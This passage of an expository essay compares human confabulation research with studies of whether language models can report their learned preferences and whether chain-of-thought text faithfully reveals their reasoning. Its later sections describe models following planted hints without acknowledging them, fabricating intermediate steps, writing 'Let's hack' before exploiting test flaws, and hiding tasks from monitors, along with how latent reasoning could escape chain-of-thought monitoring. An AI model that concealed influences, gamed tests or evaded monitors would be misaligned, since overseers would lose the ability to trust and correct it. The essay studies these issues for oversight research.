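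Part of the reason may be that older studies judged people's reports by assuming that everyone fully weighs all the attributes. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people did. Someone who correctly said they went by size alone would have seemed mistaken about how they decided.

The comparison with observers matters most, because it is the test Nisbett and Wilson proposed. Observers could see every choice and presumably had the same common sense about homes and films, yet they did clearly worse. So the choosers had some source of information that the observers lacked. It may not have been introspection in any deep sense. A person might know from experience that they hate small homes, although people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson always accepted that people remember what they were paying attention to, and could reply that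 this is not the same as observing the process of choosing. For someone deciding only whether to listen to people's reasons, it hardly matters which explanation is right, because asking people gave information that watching them did not.

The experiment made self-knowledge easier, though. Everything that could affect the choice was listed and labelled in a table, and the researchers had told people to watch how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues point out that influences may be harder to notice when nobody spells them out. They also expect people to be less accurate, or less candid, about choices that involve social bias.

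### When giving reasons changes the judgment

So far the danger has been that the reasons are wrong. Asking for them may also make the judgment itself worse.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams, ranging from good to bad, and compared their ratings with those of trained experts. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The second group's ratings correlated 0.55 with the experts', compared with only 0.11 for the students who had analysed their reasons. These details come from the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book that is sceptical of unconscious thought.

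Wilson and Schooler think that people who look for reasons find ones that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam is, and then base their judgment on those. They found a similar effect when 243 students chose between university courses. The jam result is worrying because the students' reasons matched their ratings very well. Anyone who compared the two would have found nothing wrong, because the students were accurately explaining a judgment that the search for reasons had changed.

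The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. The students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have relied on muddled memories. In an early version, five students gave their reasons right after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to settle the matter. A student who disagrees with an expert about jam also may not be mistaken. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that thinking about reasons can change someone's attitude harmlessly, and that the new attitude might be better informed.

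Better evidence comes from memory for faces. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who described a bank robber they had seen on video were then worse at picking him out of a line-up. They called this verbal overshadowing. Later studies often found a smaller effect, and Schooler (2014) calls it "sometimes difficult to replicate". Schooler helped design a much larger test, which Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) describe in a *Registered Replication Report*.

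In each laboratory, students watched a 44-second video of the robbery. Half then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, and the other half spent five minutes listing countries and their capitals. All of them later looked at eight photographs, including one of the robber. The organisers accidentally reversed two of the original experiment's steps. When they found out, they ran it again in the right order, so there are results for both orders.

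- **Description straight after the video, line-up 20 minutes later.** Across 31 laboratories, describing the robber lowered the share of correct identifications by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). The original study had found 22.
- **Description 20 minutes after the video, line-up straight after that.** Across 22 laboratories, it lowered the share by 16 points (12.1 to 20.5). The original study had found 25. All 22 laboratories got an effect in the same direction.

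The effect is real and can be large, but it depends on timing. Nobody can yet say whether the wait before the description or the short gap after it caused the effect, since both changed at once. It is also unclear whether describing a face spoils the memory of it. When people who had written a description made a mistake, they were more likely than the others to say the robber wasn't there instead of picking an innocent person. They may have become more cautious, which could only lower their scores because every line-up included the robber.

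In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, Melcher and Schooler consider the idea that describing something does harm when a person's perception is better than their vocabulary. That would put untrained regular wine drinkers at more risk than professional tasters, who have the words, or people who never drink wine, who have little skill to lose. If this is right, demanding reasons will do the most damage to judgments that are hard to explain. A sensible precaution is to record the judgment before asking for the reasons.

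### When to believe a report

People are better at reporting what went through their minds than how it got there. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of asking someone for their mother's maiden name. The name comes at once, but if you ask how they remembered it, they can only say it just came to them. People also generally know what they were paying attention to and trying to do, so "I was looking for the biggest home" deserves more trust than an account of why the biggest home appealed to them.

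People are also more likely to give the true cause if they could have noticed it and would have thought of it as a reason. The size of a home meets both conditions. People tend to overlook the order in which they saw things, the contrast with what came just before, someone's tone of voice, and things that didn't happen, such as a missing greeting. A supervisor would like to hear about most of these. But a listener is likely to share the speaker's ideas about what counts as a sensible reason, and will therefore find a confabulated answer as convincing as the speaker does.

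Professional training can make people's reports of their reasoning more accurate without basing those reports any more on how they actually decided. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say something about how they weighed the evidence, but suspected that they were reciting what they had learned in their courses. To check this, they suggested asking professionals for their weights before they had seen any cases and again afterwards. If the later answer is no more accurate than the earlier one, it adds no information about how the person decided those cases.

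Newell and Shanks recommend asking people for their reasons during the decision, if that doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards. This is partly because people forget, and Nisbett and Wilson add that they probably fall back on stock explanations as time passes. But people can give wrong reasons even when asked quickly, as the shoppers did within moments of choosing their stockings. Reports can also be accurate after a delay. The people in the homes experiment gave theirs after a hundred choices, with a compulsory wait of seven seconds before each, so the session had begun at least 11 minutes earlier. A method used a hundred times is presumably easier to remember than the reason for a single choice.

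People also differ greatly in how accurately they describe their choices. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, some people did so almost perfectly and others did worse than chance. Reasoning ability, attention, experience and people's own ratings of how well they understood themselves all failed to predict who would be accurate.

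## Can language models report what they have learned?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024, can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes it, traced the internal activity that led to the answer and found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these gave 95.

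The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but when the researchers traced the answer again within this conversation, they found the same two routes as before.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a likely reason. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but it had to find its own way of adding because nobody had written instructions for doing that inside a neural network. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own choices.

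The model uses the hidden method on more than one kind of question. The component for a 6 and a 9 also became active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal and had to work out the year, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the component for two 9s, the model's answer changed to 1998. The same structure therefore helps produce many different answers, as Davies required for tacit knowledge. The model also failed to state this knowledge when asked, which is closer to what Polanyi meant.

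Still, this is one exchange with one small model, and a different question might have got a better answer. The tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, and people need a few hours to interpret the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Testing many reports requires a faster way to find the right answer.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this problem by putting the knowledge into the models through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrow set of examples. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on choices made by 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos and Thor choosing between refrigerators.

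Each character cared about five attributes, with weights that the researchers drew at random between −100 and 100. The value of an option x to the character was

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the weight on attribute i, and the fraction rescales the attribute so that its lowest possible value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The character always picked the option with the higher total.

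Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 80 for ceiling height, and two condos match on everything else. Floor areas run from 500 to 1,500 square feet and ceilings from 8 to 12 feet, with each range scaled from 0 to 1. A condo with 1,000 square feet and 11-foot ceilings gets −60 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.75 = 30 from these two attributes. One with 600 square feet and 9-foot ceilings gets −60 × 0.1 + 80 × 0.25 = 14. This Macbeth dislikes big condos, which common sense would not have suggested, but it chooses the first one because the higher ceilings outweigh the larger floor area.

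The researchers showed the models 50 choices by each character but never the weights. Adam Morris, who led the study of people choosing homes, also worked on this one, and its remaining steps are similar. The researchers had the models make new choices, worked out which weights best explained them, and found that these came close to the targets (a correlation of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini). In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a decision as the character and to give only the five weights. The models therefore could not infer the weights from earlier choices in the conversation.

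| Correlation between reported weights and those behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before it learned the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The rise from almost nothing to about 0.5 matters most. The models had learned the weights only by practising choices, yet they could report a fair part of them as numbers without being trained to. But their choices matched the targets far more closely than their reports matched their choices, so a good deal of what they had learned was missing from the reports.

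For the last row, the researchers trained each model on the right weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations approach the 0.80 to 0.86 that people achieved with homes, although the two studies calculated them differently. This training may have given the models better access to their preferences, or it may have taught them to turn what they could already tell into numbers on this scale.

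Training on reports also helped with characters the models had never seen in that training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models relied on whatever preferences they already attributed to the character, and accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is useful because researchers will not have put there most of what an overseer wants to know about. But common sense could again explain some of the accuracy, since an outsider could probably guess some of what a model would choose for Jean Valjean, and the experiment did not include an outsider for comparison.

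Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models were introspecting. Learning to choose like Macbeth may have taught the models to describe Macbeth correctly as a side effect. The preferences also belonged to characters, so the reports may reflect knowledge about Macbeth rather than self-knowledge.

### Choosing before telling

A correct report may still be a lucky guess or a separately learned fact. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore asked whether such reports are grounded in whatever causes the choices. They used five sizes of Qwen3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, from 0.6 billion weights (0.6B) to 32 billion (32B). They left the original weights unchanged and trained adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the model's layers. As before, the training consisted only of choices.

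The researchers saved copies of the 32B model, called checkpoints, during training. At checkpoint 1000, its choices correlated 0.82 with the target preferences, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. By checkpoint 3000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The reports had improved much more than the choices, though nobody had trained the model on reports.

The early checkpoint is a clear case of tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because the model acted on preferences that it mostly could not state when asked. With more practice, it became able to state them. Shadbolt described the reverse in human experts, who often find their decisions harder to explain as practice makes them automatic.

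The accuracy of the reports also depended on whether the model could reason before answering. The figure of 0.25 comes from reports it gave immediately. When the researchers let it write out some reasoning first, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, with no drop at the early checkpoints. They tested this in only one training run and did not estimate the uncertainty. The model may have imagined a few choices and worked back to the weights, much as an outside analyst would. Either way, it seems to have had knowledge that it could report after reasoning but not immediately.

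The ability to report preferences also depended on model size. Models of every size learned to choose well, reaching a correlation of about 0.9, but only the 32B model showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The 4B and 8B models' reports correlated negatively with their choices, so they tended to claim to favour things that they chose against. Atkinson and colleagues have only a tentative explanation for this, but the training contained only choices and did not reward concealment. An overseer who finds a report that contradicts a model's behaviour should consider this case before concluding that the model is lying or withholding something.

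They also repeated the experiment with two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Across 15 training runs, only the larger, 31B model ever produced both good choices and good reports in the same run. In each of its runs, the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor, so the delay between choices and reports seen in Qwen3 does not occur in every model.

### Why the location of knowledge matters

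Each layer of a language model can use only what earlier layers have produced. So a preference that first appears in a late layer may still affect a choice but come too late for the parts of the model that put things into words. Atkinson and colleagues suspected this was the early checkpoint's problem.

They first tested the idea by ablation, removing the adapter from more and more layers to see where the match with the target preferences broke down. They did this starting from one end of the model and then from the other. In the 64-layer model, the match broke down five or six layers earlier in the later, faithful checkpoint than in the unfaithful one, so training had apparently moved the preferences to earlier layers. The faithful Gemma model's preferences were also in early layers.

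This shows only that early storage and good reports went together. A second experiment directly controlled where the preferences were stored. The 14B model has 40 layers and could not report faithfully when the researchers trained adapters on all of them. The researchers then trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and left the rest unchanged. These models reported their preferences much more faithfully and still chose well (a correlation of at least 0.75).

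To check whether any smaller adapter would have helped, the researchers trained only later layers, and the model's reports were then either unrelated to its choices or opposed to them. So with the same starting model and the same examples, the model's ability to say what it had learned depended partly on which layers were trained. An overseer should not assume that a model can't explain itself because its knowledge is too subtle for words, since the full 14B model got five numbers wrong that are easy to write down.

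### Checking a report without reading it

In these experiments, the researchers could check each report against the choices. An overseer often cannot, for example because the behaviour is too rare to observe. Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked inside the model for a sign of grounding that does not depend on the report's content.

They trained a small new adapter on top of each of the two 32B checkpoints, one early and one late, using the same choices by one new character for both. They repeated this until they had 32 pairs of models. Every model built on the early checkpoint chose well but reported badly, while every model built on the late one did both well.

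For each model, the researchers gradually turned the new adapter up from zero to full strength and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting. This produced two long lists of numbers, a and b, which they compared using

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Attribution similarity is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for choosing and reporting, and 0 if their contributions to the two tasks are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the faithful models, contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful ones, contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choosing peaked 11 layers later.

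These scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and had the model do the other task. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This suggests that the faithful models use many of the same parts for their reports and their choices.

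The test cannot yet establish that a particular model is faithful. Scores varied widely among the faithful models, and some overlapped with those of the unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as good evidence of faithfulness but a low score as weak evidence against it. A faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose account is true but has a separate cause.

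All the faithful models shared one checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones shared another, so some other difference between the checkpoints could account for part of the gap. The researchers also compared 100 characters within the early checkpoint, which avoids this problem. Attribution similarity was slightly higher for the characters whose preferences the model reported better, but the correlation was only about 0.2, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. The method also relies on adapters instead of full models, and on a very simple kind of knowledge, consisting of five weights that are added together. Real judgments about a supplier or a mammogram may not be stored so simply.

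### What an outside observer lacks

Anyone with a computer and enough of a model's choices can estimate the weights behind them more accurately than the model reports them, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. So these experiments do not show that a model knows anything about itself that others could not find out. Philosophers call such an advantage privileged access, and Nisbett and Wilson wanted evidence of it before they would credit people with self-awareness.

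*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had models compete to test how well they could predict their own behaviour. The researchers asked a model to predict a property of its answer to a question, such as whether it would name an even or odd number, or what the answer's second letter would be. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers checked its prediction by asking the question itself in a separate conversation. At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

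The researchers then trained Llama 70B and GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, on the same facts about Llama's behaviour. Llama still predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. In another experiment, they changed a model's behaviour through further training that didn't involve its predictions, and its predictions shifted to match.

This is good evidence that a model can have information about itself that another model lacks, even one trained on its behaviour. But that information may only be about what the model would do. The model could work out its answer internally and then report the second letter, much as someone can tell you what they would order from a menu by imagining ordering, without knowing why they like the dish. The method also failed on longer tasks, such as predicting features of a story, and the training did not carry over to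 related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

Siyuan Song and colleagues are more sceptical in two 2025 studies. In one, as Atkinson and colleagues summarise it, they asked models for judgments about language. Models seemed to have an advantage in describing themselves, but similarity explained most of it, since models that behave alike also describe each other well. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) concerns temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into picking each word. A model wrote a sentence and judged whether its temperature had been high or low, and other models made the same judgment from the prompt and the sentence.

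The researchers argue that a correct answer counts as introspection only if the model does better than an outsider with the same text. This standard is sensible because a rambling, disjointed sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader, so a model could answer correctly without any inner access. But temperature is an odd thing to ask about, because the randomness normally enters after the network has finished its calculation for each word. The network's only evidence of it is the text, which everyone else can read too. A model might fail this test and still have access to a preference stored in its weights.

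Training may explain some of the disagreement. The models in *Looking Inward* showed no useful ability to predict themselves until they were trained to do so, whereas the temperature study tested models without such training. An overseer should therefore not expect much privileged access from a model that hasn't been trained for it.

### Noticing a change from the inside

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) set stricter conditions. A report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. That influence must also run inside the model, because a model that has written several sentences about the sea could infer its state by reading them. Finally, the model should register the state as its own before reporting it, though Lindsey's experiments give only indirect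 evidence on this point.

To test this, Lindsey induced the state artificially. In one example, "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on ordinary text, which left a pattern that represents capitals. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey explained that someone might inject a thought in this way and asked whether the model noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this.

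Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, did this about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength, and other models did it less often. Some older Claude models failed partly out of reluctance to take part, since versions trained not to refuse requests did better. The experiment shows that a model's report can depend directly on its internal state, but not that the rest of the report is true. When a model adds that the thought feels "overly intense", nobody can check this, and Lindsey thinks such details may be made up.

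Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which shoppers explained why they had picked a jam they had not picked. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey also planted the pattern for "bread" in its earlier activity, the model accepted the word as its own. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, not just on whether the word made sense, and tampering with that state could make the answer wrong.

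Later work has been less encouraging. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. In some runs nothing had been altered, to catch models that always say yes. Over the main set of trials, the models distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones about as well as guessing would, with an AUC of 0.5007 compared with 0.5 for guessing.

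The models' internal activity did, however, contain information about whether it had been altered. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell altered runs from unaltered ones. It was right 95.8% of the time in one model and 75% in another. A model trained to make this kind of report correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in a test with new alterations. One untrained model always gave the same answer, but was noticeably less confident in it when Ferrara had altered its activity.

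These models were probably much smaller than Claude Opus 4, so the two results may not conflict. Ferrara's alterations were also arbitrary, and ordinary training does not reward a model for learning to report them. A hidden preference that guides many decisions could be easier to report. But Ferrara's results fit those from the early Qwen checkpoint, where a model also contained information that it did not put into words. They also suggest that training can sometimes enable a model to report such information.

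### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

A model trained to explain its own behaviour could learn explanations that are out of date. The training examples describe how the model behaved when they were collected, and the training itself may change that behaviour.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that this need not happen. The researchers studied cues that might influence a model's answer, such as the line "Hint: A" before a multiple-choice question. They asked the model whether its answer would change without the cue and, if so, to what. This is like asking the stocking shoppers whether position had affected their choice. The researchers could check the model's reply by removing the cue and asking the original question again.

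Researchers trained an 8B Qwen3 model on correct explanations of its original behaviour, while penalising it for behaving differently from before. Its behaviour drifted a little anyway. In cases where the old explanation no longer fitted, the model's own explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on the task with hints. The figure was 82% on a second task, in which the model judged whether people had behaved badly in stories they had posted online, and the cue was whether the story was in the first or third person. It was 63% on a third task, about whether a user's stated role affects a refusal.

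The researchers call this introspective coupling. It appeared even when the explanations came from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen on only 53% of the examples. Overall accuracy did fall in that case, from 88% to 69%. When the researchers dropped the penalty and let the model's behaviour drift freely, the coupling disappeared, and the model's explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

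Guo and colleagues also copied the model's internal activity from one version of a question into another, one location at a time, and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Across locations, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model they had trained without the penalty. This agrees with Atkinson and colleagues' finding, from a different method, that explanations are more accurate when they share mechanisms with the behaviour they describe.

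These explanations reveal more about causes than predictions of a second letter do, because they indicate whether a particular cue made a difference. The model may still produce them by working out what it would answer without the hint, and each model learned to explain only one type of cue. The question also named the cue, and an overseer who had never thought of the hint would not have known to ask about it.

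## When does a model's reasoning have to pass through words?

The explanations discussed so far came after the model had decided. Many models also write text before they answer, called the chain of thought. Developers train today's reasoning models to write long ones, sometimes thousands of words for one hard problem. An overseer might hope to learn more from this text than from a later explanation, because the model takes it as input while working on the problem and sometimes could not reach the answer without it.

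### Why a model needs a scratchpad

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, because the text so far passes through its layers only once. If a problem needs more steps in a row than the layers can provide, the model has to write the next word before finishing them.

The word a model produces on one pass can be an intermediate result. It becomes part of the text and enters at the first layer on the next pass, where the model can build on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the standard design, this is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. Any long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to go through the text at some point.

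*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model squares both sides (25 and 144), adds the squares (169), takes the square root (13) and adds up the three sides (30). Each step needs the result of the one before. A large model might do four such steps in one pass, but it could not do several thousand.

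Pattern recognition, by contrast, can be done largely in parallel. To choose between Macbeth's condos, a model has to multiply each of five attributes by its weight and add up the results. None of the multiplications depends on another, so the model can do them all at once. Handling fifty attributes would take hardly more layers than handling five.

This suggests that a model's knowledge is most likely to stay tacit in judgments that combine many small cues at once, such as whether a paragraph sounds like Jane Austen. A model can make such a judgment in a single step without writing anything down, whereas it has to write down intermediate results during a long calculation.

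But each line of the trail also comes from a single step. The triangle solution includes Pythagoras's theorem but not what made the model think of it, and Barez and colleagues note that a chain of thought does not show why a model takes one path over another. In a difficult proof, knowing what to try next may be most of the skill. Ryle's stupid chess player had memorised all the maxims but lacked this knowledge. So a model can write out a complete proof while the knowledge it used to find the proof stays tacit.

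### Planting a hint

Researchers often test a chain of thought by adding something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. They check whether the answer changes, then whether the chain of thought mentions the addition.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on questions where it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong answers. The shoppers who praised the knit of the right-hand stockings also gave reasons that left out what had influenced their choice. These early models, though, had not been trained to reason at length.

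Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues say models usually followed the hints, but a larger experiment with similar hints suggests this claim is too strong.

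*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. Depending on the model, the hint changed the answer to the hinted one in 20% to 45% of runs. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

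| What the hint told the model | Affected answers where the chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

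Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' tests. This does not show that models became more candid between 2025 and 2026. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging one, and possible updates to the model. Grading the same texts another way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

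The bigger difference was between the chain of thought and the final answer. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports newer results for a more capable model. In some of its tests, a second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether a planted change affected the answer. At most chain-of-thought lengths, Astra's reasoning was less informative across these and other tests than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. Much of the gap closed when Astra's chains of thought were longer.

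The gap remained in one set of health questions, where the planted change was a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought read like an independent argument for them. Astra did cite the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did. So the final answer can sometimes reveal an influence that the chain of thought leaves out, although Young found far more cases where the chain of thought revealed an influence that the final answer left out.

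In 2023 the main worry was that a chain of thought would give the wrong reasons. With Astra, an overseer also has to worry that there will be very little chain of thought to read.

### Could the model have noticed the hint?

A hint that a model omits may have been a tacit cause, one that affected the answer without the model being able to report it. The omission alone therefore doesn't show that the model concealed the hint.

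This can't explain most of the omissions from final answers, because the models had usually mentioned the hint in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts such cases by where the hint appears, and its figures imply that in about 12% of them it appears in neither the reasoning nor the final answer. But a model may mention a hint without recognising its influence. It might write that a professor favours option C, argue for C on other grounds, and have no way of telling that the professor's opinion decided its answer.

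Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether models leave hints out because they summarise. They sampled 128 responses to each question and kept the n that had switched to the hinted answer. If c of those mentioned the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among k of them is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. The thinking behind this is that a model that merely summarises should mention the hint on some attempts, while one that cannot report it should stay silent however often one asks.

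The results depended on the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggested answer, the chance rose to almost 0.9 with 16 attempts for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 0.5 for two small Llama models. When the hint was in the question's metadata, or consisted of black squares marking the suggested option, extra attempts made little difference for any of these three models. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, improved with more attempts on those hints, though less than on the professor's.

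So the small models could sometimes report the professor's influence, and a single transcript that doesn't mention it does not show that they couldn't. But 0.9 is less reassuring than it sounds. If only 10 out of 100 transcripts mention a hint, 16 drawn at random will include at least one mention about 84% of the time. An overseer who reads one transcript would find no mention nine times out of ten. Zaman and Srivastava also used a language model to detect the mentions, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of those that existed.

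The black squares are a better candidate for a tacit cause than the metadata hint, which is a plain line of text giving the answer. Any of these models could presumably have repeated that line if asked, but they may lack information about its effect on their answers. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to say whether its answer would change without a hint, which suggests that training can supply this information. The models may therefore fail to mention the hint because they lack training, not because of a permanent limit.

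Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether an unmentioned hint acts through the chain of thought or around it. They took one chain of thought written without the hint and one written with it that never mentioned it, then swapped them between the two versions of the question. If p is the probability of the hinted answer,

direct effect = p(question with hint, old text) − p(question without hint, old text)

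indirect effect = p(question without hint, new text) − p(question without hint, old text)

averaged over many questions. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models. The text produced under the hint pushed the model towards the hinted answer even after the researchers had removed the hint. Presumably the hint led the model to write arguments for that answer, and the arguments then did some of the work. An overseer who read them would see part of the real cause without seeing what had prompted it.

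A chain of thought can be false as well as incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a calculation that passed through 0.8 on its way to 4. Researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the hint and picked 0.8 because it led to 4. The tracing shows why the model wrote 0.8, but not whether the model could have reported that reason.

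Another approach is to ask the model about its own work afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines correct answers that contained an illogical step the model had not flagged. In a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified a step as illogical in all 13 of its confirmed cases, but also in 40 of the other 56 solutions, so it did not distinguish between them very well. Even accurate detection would not necessarily show that the model had recognized the errors while writing, since people often spot mistakes on rereading that they missed the first time.

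The objection is strongest for influences that only change the odds. Suppose a patient's opinion raises the chance of one answer from 40% to 55%. In any single conversation the model might well have given that answer anyway, and only someone comparing many conversations could detect the influence. It would be unfair to accuse the model of concealing the influence, although an overseer would still want to know about it.

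### What has to be written and what tends to be

A model can easily use a hint without mentioning it, because copying "C" from the prompt takes little computation and requires no intermediate results that the model would have to write down.

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguish between necessity, where a model can't succeed at a task without reasoning in text, and propensity, where it could but tends to reason in text anyway. Propensity is useful for oversight because models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. But this habit can change, for instance if training rewards shorter or nicer-looking text. Tests with planted hints mostly measure the habit, so a poor result is weak evidence about tasks where a model has to reason in text.

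The argument from necessity goes as follows.

1. The worst things an AI system could do, such as sabotaging a project or copying itself to an outside computer without being noticed, probably take long and careful planning.
2. In the standard design, long serial reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought.
3. Models learn to write from human text, so people can understand the chain of thought by default.
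4. Someone who reads it therefore has a good chance of catching such a plan.

The second step has good support. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to hide a task from a monitor, Astra sometimes succeeded, but never with maths problems it needed to reason through in writing. The first step is less certain. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. They also accept that the text could contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

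The third step still holds, though less firmly than before. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. A specialist or another model may still understand shorthand that an ordinary reader cannot.

A monitor does not need a complete account of a model's reasoning. On its alignment blog, OpenAI gives the example of a chain of thought that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4, which anyone who knows that fact can still follow. OpenAI therefore cares about faithfulness only so far as it helps a monitor. This is sensible for catching a plan to cause harm, but it helps much less with understanding an expert judgment. A model that writes "this applicant seems evasive" has revealed its conclusion, but it may never have needed to put the cues behind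 that conclusion into words.

### Reasoning without text

The second step of the argument depends on the model's design. When a model picks a word, it discards most of the information in its internal state, which consists of thousands of numbers. Some newer designs avoid this. One passes the internal state back in as the next input, in place of a word. Another, called recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times before each word. Researchers call both latent reasoning.

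Either design lets a model take more steps in a row without writing anything. With enough of these steps, a plan that once had to appear in the text could stay in the vectors, and a monitor could read only what the model still tended to write. Researchers could still study the reasoning by probing the vectors, but nobody could read it directly. A mixed design might still need text for the longest problems.

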